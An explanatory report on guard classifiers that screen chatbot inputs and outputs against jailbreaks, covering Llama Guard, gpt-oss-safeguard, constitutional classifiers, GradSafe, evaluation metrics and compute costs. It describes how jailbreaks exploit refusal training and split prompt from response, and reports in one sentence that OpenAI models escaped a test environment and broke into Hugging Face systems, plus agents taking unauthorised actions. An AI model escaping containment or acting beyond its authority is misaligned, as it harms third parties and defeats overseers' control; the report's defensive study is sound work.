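# Guard models as a defence against jailbreak prompts, and what they cost in data and compute

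## What guard models are and how defences against jailbreaks are measured

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens the text going into a large language model, and often the text coming out, and blocks whatever breaks a set of rules. The protected model is the language model that users talk to and the guard defends. Developers already train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon, but they add guard models because that training can fail. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to get help that the chatbot is trained to refuse.

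### Why a model that refuses can still be talked round

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to the order in which a language model learns. It first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then to follow instructions, and it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. They called the first of two resulting weaknesses "competing objectives". Training rewards the model for continuing a text plausibly, following instructions and staying safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that the model is more likely to comply than refuse. The second weakness, "mismatched generalization", arises because the early training covers far more kinds of text than the refusal examples do, so a model may understand an oddly presented request but not have learned to refuse it.

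Wei and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts adapted from the companies' own red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to break a defence) and 317 more that they did not look at until they had finished collecting data. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the companies' tests. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy, so the figure measures how often the models failed to refuse, not how dangerous their answers were.

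Those models are long obsolete, but the explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sorts the failures of safety training into the same two kinds. Wei and colleagues also argued that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since otherwise an attacker can exploit abilities that the model has and the mechanism lacks. This is hard to reconcile with the wish for a small guard that needs little compute.

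In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. But finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times more expert effort on one model than on another released six months earlier. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model. People can therefore measure a defence by how much harder it makes attacks and how much it burdens everyone else.

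### Two places to put a defence

A defence can sit in the protected model itself, in its weights or its trained behaviour. Refusal training is the common example of such a built-in defence. Or it can sit outside, in a guard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, draws the same line between "behavioral alignment" and "detection and intervention", and sorts the detectors into three main designs:

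- An ordinary language model that receives an instruction to say whether a text is harmful. This is quick to set up, but compute and delay grow with every text it has to check.
- A language model that developers have trained specially as a classifier. It takes longer to build and usually costs less to run than the prompted kind.
- A linear probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text. Probes are the cheapest to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the protected model.

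The probe doesn't fit this distinction perfectly, because it is a separate classifier but works only on another model's internals. The distinction still matters in practice because a company can retrain a guard without changing the protected model. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one.

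Few large developers put their defences in only one place. Anthropic combines classifiers with safety training, access controls and monitoring, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists a similar set of layers. So the dispute is mostly about where to put additional effort, and about what smaller operators should do when they cannot afford every layer.

### From content moderation to guard models

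Guard models developed from tools that screened what people wrote to each other. Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, scores comments for toxicity and has been used by publishers and researchers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats it as measurement infrastructure whose loss will affect the field. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In August 2022, OpenAI released a free moderation endpoint that classifies text sent by developers. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) describes classifiers for sexual, hateful and violent content and for content that promotes self-harm. A later version, built on GPT-4o, also handles images.

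These services were poor at spotting dangerous requests to a chatbot. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a paper proposing a detector that needs no training of its own, tested several of them on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. OpenAI's endpoint caught 14.5% of the unsafe prompts and Perspective API 14.8%. This is not very surprising, since a politely worded request for something dangerous may contain nothing that a toxicity detector would flag.

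In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned as a guard on about 10,000 prompts and responses. In the same test it caught 39.6%. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a newer guard, credits Llama Guard with setting the pattern that others followed, in which an instruction-following language model classifies prompts and responses using a list of risks. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, reports that Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, more than a hundred times as many as Llama Guard. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a smaller design that competes on accuracy with guards 23 to 90 times its size.

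### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Most guards produce a score for each text, and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the guard blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 prompts arrive, of which 100 are jailbreaks and 900 are harmless. The same guard gives these results at two thresholds:

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked | 70 | 95 |
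| Jailbreaks missed | 30 | 5 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 9 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts let through | 891 | 810 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| False refusal rate | 1% | 10% |

Recall is the share of jailbreaks that the guard blocks (70 of 100 in the first column). Precision is the share of blocked prompts that were jailbreaks (70 of 79). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks (9 of 900). With the threshold lowered to 0.4, in the second column, the guard blocks 25 more jailbreaks but also 81 more harmless prompts. F1 falls, though an operator worried about nerve agents might well prefer the lower threshold.

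Precision depends on how common attacks are, and on a real service they are presumably much rarer than one in ten. If only 100 prompts in a million were jailbreaks, the guard at the 0.8 threshold would still catch 70 of them, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than one block in a hundred would be justified. Recall and the false refusal rate would be unchanged. A good F1 score on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to what the guard's users will experience.

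To compare guards without choosing a single threshold, researchers compute precision and recall at every threshold and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. For a classifier that guesses at random, the AUPRC is about equal to the share of harmful prompts in the test set, so scores from different test sets can't be compared directly. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, random guessing would score about 0.44.

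F1 and AUPRC can give quite different impressions. On ToxicChat, Xie and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.246 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.517 for Llama Guard, but the AUPRC figures were much closer, at 0.604 and 0.635. Much of the gap in F1 seems to come from the tools' default thresholds, with OpenAI's set so that the endpoint blocks few prompts but is usually right when it does (its precision was 0.815). Xie and colleagues also use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so the "jailbreak detection" scores in their tables cover plain harmful requests as well as those written to get around a model's safeguards.

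For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this extra blocking a "safety margin". Moving a classifier's threshold can only reduce missed harmful requests by blocking more harmless ones, or the reverse. Retraining can sometimes reduce both errors, or reduce one without increasing the other much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% after the company rewrote the guard's constitution (the written list of permitted and forbidden content from which it generates training data) and retrained the classifier. Some of that improvement may simply reflect a narrower rule about what to block.

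### What an attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that pass the guard and get the harmful answer from the protected model, so it measures the whole system, while recall measures only the guard. If a guard misses 30% of attacks and the protected model alone would refuse half of all attacks, the attack success rate would be 15%, provided the two fail independently. They may not, since a prompt that confuses one language model can confuse another.

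Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, reports these measures together. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, guards cut the attack success rate of a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within statistical noise, and compute rose by 23.7%.

Even when few attempts succeed, an attacker who keeps trying may get through. In a November 2026 contest recorded in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs red-teaming competitions, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% on the hardest of 24 models to break to 11.4% on the easiest. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them against the hardest model would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. In Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, which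 involved more than 300,000 chats, Anthropic found that four participants got through all eight of its forbidden questions. That is a tiny percentage, but one of the four used a universal jailbreak, which the guards were meant to prevent.

Some testers therefore measure the effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit, so a skilled attacker might spend less.

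None of these numbers measures severity, so a jailbreak that extracts something any search engine would supply counts the same as one that helps an expert. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique covers, how easily it can be turned into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum that November.

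### Units of compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N usually denotes how many there are. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model takes in and produces text. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token.

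Training also needs a gradient, which is a list giving, for each parameter, how much the model's error would change if that parameter moved slightly. Computing it means working backwards through the model and finding, at each layer, how the error depends on both the layer's inputs and its parameters. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or 4N FLOPs per token, so the two passes together take about 6N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs.

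At about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a hypothetical guard with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 billion FLOPs per token. If the guard and the protected model process the same text, the guard adds 4% to the compute of a model with 200 billion parameters, which uses 400 billion FLOPs per token, and 100% to that of a model its own size. The same guard can therefore be a much larger relative expense for a small company running a small model. This estimate is rough because it ignores the extra compute that long conversations require. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter count should include only those.

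### The costs, and the three positions

People who call guards cheap or expensive are often talking about different things. At least six costs need separate accounts:

- Collecting and labelling data, whether people write the examples or another model generates them. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples to one early moderation model to lift its AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.
- Training, which the developer pays for once per version of the guard.
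- Inference overhead, the extra compute that the defence uses each time the protected model runs, as a share of the model's own.
- Delay, which FLOPs do not capture. Even a small guard holds up the answer if it has to finish before the first word appears.
- False refusals, which fall on users and appear on no computing bill.
- Upkeep, meaning new data, new rules and retraining as attackers and protected models change.

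Critics such as Xie and colleagues hold that fine-tuning a guard takes too much data and training, and that signals inside an existing model can be used to detect jailbreak prompts instead. Other researchers would build resistance into the protected model itself, so that no second model is needed. The companies that run guards reply that they now add little compute and cause few false refusals.

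## The case for a separate guard model

Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team all build guard models, and their reasons for keeping the guard separate from the model it protects overlap. One reason is that a guard can specialise. It only has to classify, whereas a chatbot has to write code, answer medical questions and refuse the right requests, and training that improves one of these skills can make another worse. Anthropic first tried prompted classifiers, then moved to fine-tuned ones, partly to save compute and partly because fine-tuning let the company add training examples wherever testers found a gap.

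A separate guard is also easier to change, as Anthropic's quick repair of the Fable 5 safeguards showed, and retraining it does not disturb anything customers have built on the protected model's behaviour. Because most guards take in text and return a verdict, one guard can in principle serve many models. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, so a small company can put a guard in front of a model that it did not train and could not afford to retrain. Reuse across models has some support from Anthropic, which in January 2026 compared two generations of guards that were protecting different Claude models. It argued that the difference between the models hardly mattered because the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier.

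Finally, a guard can catch what the protected model lets through. Anthropic compares its defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes line up. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from an outside assessment of biological risks, for which OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in a benchmark about evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. The guards would therefore have made up for a lapse in the model's own refusals, but they would also have hidden it, since it showed only when OpenAI turned them off.

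The same episode weakens the argument that a separate guard model is easier to update. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the update, the model refused every request in the benchmark. A developer with OpenAI's resources can apparently repair a model's own refusals in about a week, though a company that runs somebody else's model usually can't.

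A guard is also not fully independent of the model it protects. Anthropic fine-tuned its first constitutional classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so guard and model may well have missed some of the same attacks.

### The Llama Guard pattern

Llama Guard is the easiest design to follow, because it is still an ordinary language model. Meta took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it to answer one question about a conversation. Each check goes like this:

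1. The operator's software puts together a prompt for the guard. It contains an instruction to look for unsafe content, a numbered list of harm categories with a description of each, the conversation itself, and a note on whether to judge the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. The guard processes all this and, as any language model does, computes a probability for every token that could come next.
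3. After fine-tuning, nearly all of that probability falls on two answers, "safe" and "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is the score.
4. The software compares the score with the operator's threshold and blocks the text if the score is higher. The guard can also go on to write the numbers of the categories that the text violates, which is useful if the operator wants to answer a message about self-harm differently from one about weapons.

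The score comes from the raw numbers, called logits, that the model computes for each possible next token. If the logit for "unsafe" is u, the logit for "safe" is s, and other tokens are negligible, then the score, which is the probability of "unsafe", is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u − s)). For example, if the logits are 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", the difference is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. An operator would block this text with a threshold of 0.5 but allow it with a threshold of 0.9. Choosing whichever word has the higher probability is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

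Meta's original list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A model could easily memorise six categories and ignore the list in its prompt, so Meta varied the list during training. It shuffled the numbering, removed categories that the text did not violate from some examples, and in others removed every violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". A model has to use the list to do well on these examples, which is why an operator can edit the categories later without retraining. It is less certain how well the guard handles a category unlike any in its training.

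### Reading the policy at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, extends the editable list to a written policy, which can be a long document with definitions and exceptions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a model that takes the policy and the content to classify, and returns a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI first built the approach for its own use. Edits to the policy take effect at the next request. A service for pharmacists and a homework helper could run the same guard with different policies, even if only the pharmacists' policy permitted questions about lethal doses.

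gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a decision, such as which clause of the policy might apply and whether an exception covers the case. This should help most with policies too complex to apply in a single step. A human moderator can also check the reasoning when a user complains, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

A guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict is slower, because a language model can read a thousand tokens of conversation in one parallel pass but has to write its own tokens one at a time. Llama Guard's verdict takes roughly one token, while a guard that first writes 300 tokens of reasoning needs about 300 more passes. Help Net Security lists four situations that suit gpt-oss-safeguard: the harm is new or changing, the subject is too complex for a small classifier, there are too few examples to train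 one, or accurate and explainable labels matter more than speed. This implies that a trained classifier is the better choice when the harm is stable, examples are plentiful, and the verdict has to arrive before the user notices a pause.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its trained classifiers against three prompted ones built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One received only instructions, another reasoned step by step before judging, and the third saw 32 worked examples. The trained pair used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet it blocked more jailbreaks than any of the three, added fewer refusals and needed less compute. It had the advantage of training data written for the subject of the test, chemical weapons, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since. But the result shows that a large general model with good instructions is not necessarily a better guard than a smaller specialised one.

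Policy-reading guards must be good at following written instructions, which creates a risk that they will also follow instructions that users may have put in the text being judged.

### From a constitution to training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in January 2025, fall between these designs. People write the rules in plain language, as they do for gpt-oss-safeguard, but use them mainly before deployment, to determine what the training data contains.

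The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Anthropic calls the permitted categories essential for limiting false refusals. That makes sense, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples of chemistry would have little basis for distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic substantially expanded the permitted list when it revised the system to refuse less.

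A language model then writes the examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write half the data. This model writes requests covering every category in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless responses to them. A second model, given a prompt, removes any refusals. Otherwise, refusals could end up among the harmful responses, and the classifier would learn to block them. Anthropic asks for each example to fit a category, so it knows the label in advance and nobody has to label the examples by hand.

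The next step is augmentation, which means making altered copies of each example. Anthropic's software translates the text into other languages, paraphrases it, changes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot), applies known jailbreaking techniques, and combines these changes. Each copy keeps the original label because its meaning hasn't changed. This directly addresses the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, since the guard at least learns from many unusual forms of the same content.

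Augmentation only reuses techniques Anthropic already has, so the company adds automated red-teaming. It gives the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asks it to write new ones, with the synthetic requests as the forbidden questions. For attacks that span a long text or several turns, the model first writes a template and then fills it in with further calls.

The last part of the training data is a pool of harmless prompts and responses, which helps keep the classifiers from blocking legitimate use. Anthropic collected it from outside contractors, not from its customers' conversations. The proportion of each kind of data matters, and so does the total amount, which Anthropic varied in separate experiments.

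The constitution and the variety of examples the generating model can produce limit how much a guard built this way can cover. To check that the classifiers had learned to detect more than the kinds of jailbreak in their training data, Anthropic also tested them on 5,681 attempts that used techniques and alterations absent from the augmentation. The method's main practical advantage is that people can change what the guard covers by rewriting the constitution and running the pipeline again. Anthropic did this in the same paper, replacing a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with one on chemical weapons alone. The resulting data can also train other kinds of guard, including linear probes.

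Anthropic trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. A template describing the task surrounds the whole prompt, and the model's next token is the verdict. The output classifier needed a different design.

### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots show their answers as they write them. If a guard judged only finished answers, the operator would have to either make users wait for the complete text or let them read harmful material before the guard had checked it. Anthropic's output classifier avoids this by giving a new score after every token. It uses a linear value head, a small added layer that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers at each token, instead of writing out a judgement. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), then turns the result, a logit z, into a probability.

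Each training answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. For an answer of T tokens, Anthropic trains the classifier to minimise this loss:

L = λ × L_NTP + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

Here p₁ is the estimated probability, from the first token alone, that the whole answer is harmful, p₂ is the estimate from the first two tokens, and so on. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. It equals −ln p when the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a harmful answer, a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.30. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token of the text, and λ sets its weight. Anthropic includes it as regularisation, to make the model less likely to fit the labels too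 narrowly and lose what it has already learned about language.

Under this loss, even the bland opening words of a harmful answer are labelled "harmful", so the score becomes a forecast of whether the full answer will be harmful. If 30% of the training answers with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, predicting 0.3 for that opening gives the lowest average loss. The forecast should move towards 0 or 1 as an answer becomes more specific. If it rises above the threshold, the software blocks the output and stops the stream, ideally before the model has written the dangerous part.

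Stopping is irreversible, however, and this creates a difficulty for training. Take an invented harmless answer of five tokens, in which the classifier wrongly gives a high score to the third:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Total BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at each token | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.13 |
| Highest score so far | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 5.76 |

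With a threshold of 0.7, the guard would cut this answer off at the third token, so the user would never receive the rest, even though the later scores are low. A loss based on each token's separate score counts the error at only one of the five tokens. If p is instead the highest score so far, the loss also counts the error at every later token, and the total more than doubles.

Anthropic found that using the highest score improved performance, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token then produces a training signal. Anthropic therefore blends the highest score with the separate token scores. Training starts with only the separate scores and shifts steadily until, three quarters of the way through, it uses only the highest score.

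To score every token, the classifier can store its intermediate results and process only the newest token each time. It then processes about 1,000 tokens in total for a 1,000-token answer, whereas a guard that stored nothing and reread the answer after every new token would process about 500,000.

The rest of the software has to act on the classifier's score immediately. In Anthropic's first large test, a deployment fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to this fault. Alibaba's Qwen team has also built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that classifies each token as the protected model produces it. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some operators would allow and others would not.

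A system with two classifiers has two thresholds to set, and they interact. Anthropic tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits were 5% for single questions and a rise of 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the limit was a rise of 5 percentage points.

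### Judging the answer together with the prompt

The 2025 output classifier read only the response, and a response can be impossible to judge without the prompt. "Yes, twice that amount" could refer to sugar or a sedative. Anthropic knew of this weakness and had trained the input classifier to block prompts designed to make the response unintelligible on its own. Further testing showed that some attacks could still exploit the separation between the two classifiers.

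In January 2026 Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. Then, while the protected model writes, it checks the response in batches of tokens, using the whole conversation as context. This second check can also stop a harmful request that the first one missed, because the harm may become recognisable once the answer begins.

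Anthropic found that its existing input classifiers already worked well on whole exchanges, so it used one of them and did not need a new training method. In red-teaming, serious failures per attempt fell by more than half, though the numbers of failures were small. The guard needed about 50% more compute because a larger model now had to read the responses too, and Anthropic offset this increase with a cascade.

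In 2023, Llama Guard could already classify a chatbot's reply using the user's message as context. Anthropic's design does this while the chatbot is still generating the reply, so it can stop a harmful one before it is complete.

### How developers use guards now

In Anthropic's current design, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a probe and an external classifier, which together make the final decision. Anthropic ran this system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", meaning that it scored real conversations without affecting them. Using a probe loses some of the portability that makes separate guards attractive, but Anthropic found that probes and external classifiers detect different things, so together they do better than either alone. The company is also considering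 ways to feed the classifiers' signals directly into how the protected model writes its answers, which would further blur the line between a guard and a built-in defence.

OpenAI set out its own approach in November 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes it in the most detail. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, runs safeguards that judge requests and actions and block dangerous ones, and monitors for abnormal behaviour. If one of these layers fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can step in. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolation alone could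 not contain highly capable models.

How much OpenAI relies on guards depends on a model's stage of development. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, it adds classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they will be for the public. After release, according to 日本時事新聞, it combines those classifiers with later investigations, in which AI agents and people look for misuse across several accounts. A guard that checks one conversation at a time could not detect misuse spread across accounts.

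A flagged request does not always end in a refusal. SC Media quotes OpenAI as saying it may block the output, "route prompts to safer or less capable models", or pass the case on for enforcement, which can involve human review. Anthropic likewise diverts some requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user still gets an answer, even if it is a poorer one.

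OpenAI has recently worked on both the model and its guards, and evidently did not see strong guards as a reason to stop improving refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, separate safety classifiers and offline detection as parts of one system. With GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that read the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it worked more on the model itself, which refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and gave the monitoring of high-risk users more context.

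Guard models now have a use beyond jailbreaks, because an AI agent might take an action that nobody authorised even when the user is innocent. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for this and stop the work automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action before the task continues, while elsewhere the task stops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also says that monitoring cannot replace good training of the model itself, and that the company aims for future models to behave well enough never to trigger the classifiers.

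## The case that guards cost too much and the model's own signals will do

Xie and colleagues argued in 2024 that training a guard takes too many labelled examples and too much compute. They wrote that existing detection methods, including moderation services such as OpenAI's and fine-tuned guards such as Llama Guard, "often require extensive and resource-intensive data collection and training processes". An operator can avoid collecting data and training a guard by asking an ordinary chatbot whether a prompt is safe, but they found this imprecise. When asked, Llama 2 flagged 99% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and also about three quarters of the safe ones.

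The objection consists of three claims: the data is expensive, the training is expensive, and neither is necessary, because a chatbot that has learned to refuse already contains a signal that can be used to identify dangerous prompts. Xie and colleagues offer little evidence for the first two. They mention the roughly 10,000 examples behind Llama Guard but don't say what it cost to collect them or train on them. Their experiments test the third claim, as does most of the later research. This focus is reasonable, because the costs don't matter to an operator who can do without the data and the training.

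### How GradSafe works

Their detector, GradSafe, computes a gradient, as developers do in training, but only reads it and leaves the model as it is.

GradSafe attaches the reply "Sure" to the user's prompt and computes the loss, which is large when the model gives that reply a low probability. The gradient of this loss shows how the parameters would have to change to make "Sure" more likely. Xie and colleagues conjectured that, for a dangerous prompt, this change would mean undoing the model's safety training. Dangerous prompts should therefore produce similar gradients in the parameters that matter most for safety, and harmless prompts should not.

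GradSafe measures the similarity of two lists of numbers, a and b, by their cosine, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96.

The operator sets the detector up once for each protected model:

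1. Run four reference prompts, two unsafe and two safe, each with the reply "Sure", and compute a gradient for each. The safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.
2. Cut every gradient into slices. A slice is one row or one column of one of the model's parameter matrices, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has about 2.5 million of them.
3. In each slice, average the two unsafe gradients to make a reference, and compute the cosine similarity of all four gradients with it.
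4. Subtract the safe prompts' average similarity from the unsafe prompts' average, and keep the slices where this gap is larger than 1.

After that, GradSafe computes one gradient for each new prompt and compares it with the reference in every slice it has kept. It averages the similarities and flags the prompt if the average is above 0.25, the threshold Xie and colleagues set.

Requiring a gap of more than 1 is strict. A cosine can't exceed 1, so a slice qualifies only if the safe prompts' average similarity is below zero, meaning that they tend to push those parameters in the opposite direction. In Llama 2, about 200,000 slices qualified, or 8%. The rule is needed because two unsafe prompts will always look fairly similar to their own average. Even two gradients of equal length at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average.

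Here is an invented model with three slices, and two new prompts, of which X is dangerous and Y is harmless:

| Slice | Unsafe references (average) | Safe references (average) | Gap | Kept | Prompt X | Prompt Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | −0.30 | 1.25 | Yes | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | No | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | −0.25 | 1.10 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |

GradSafe ignores slice B, where every prompt produces much the same gradient. Prompt X scores (0.70 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.40, so GradSafe flags it, while prompt Y scores −0.05 and GradSafe lets it through. If slice B were included, Y would score 0.23, just under the threshold.

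### GradSafe against Llama Guard and GPT-4

With only those four reference prompts, GradSafe on Llama 2 beat Llama Guard, which Meta had fine-tuned from a model of the same family and size. Its AUPRC was 0.755 against 0.635 on ToxicChat and 0.936 against 0.889 on XSTest. The results at fixed thresholds also include chatbots that Xie and colleagues simply asked for a verdict:

| Detector | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 | ToxicChat precision | XSTest precision | ToxicChat recall | XSTest recall |
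|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | 0.373 | 0.672 | 0.241 | 0.509 | 0.822 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.604 | 0.921 | 0.475 | 0.878 | 0.831 | 0.970 |
| Llama Guard | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.744 | 0.813 | 0.396 | 0.825 |
| GradSafe | 0.707 | 0.900 | 0.753 | 0.856 | 0.667 | 0.950 |

GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest, with no training for the task and no reference prompts. Xie and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being a better model than Llama 2, and they could not try GradSafe on GPT-4 because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to its gradients. But the result weakens their case that prompted judges are imprecise, because the imprecision, at least on XSTest, seems to have come from Llama 2.

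GradSafe's whole lead on ToxicChat comes from choosing the right slices of the gradient. When the researchers compared entire gradients instead, the AUPRC fell to 0.633, almost exactly Llama Guard's score. Results also depend on the reference prompts. With pairs of unsafe prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten, the average AUPRC on XSTest was 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042, so an unlucky pair could easily do worse than Llama Guard's 0.889. Using five unsafe prompts raised the average to 0.928 and halved the spread. An operator would be wise to use more than two, and even ten take little work to write.

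In another experiment, Xie and colleagues did use labelled data. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns how much weight to give each of the similarities from the kept slices, on ToxicChat's training set of about 5,000 prompts. With a fifth of that set, or about 1,000 prompts, it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on the whole set. This supports the claim that a detector which starts from the model's gradients needs fewer labels, which is weaker than the paper's main claim. Labels still helped, since training on the full set raised GradSafe's AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.816.

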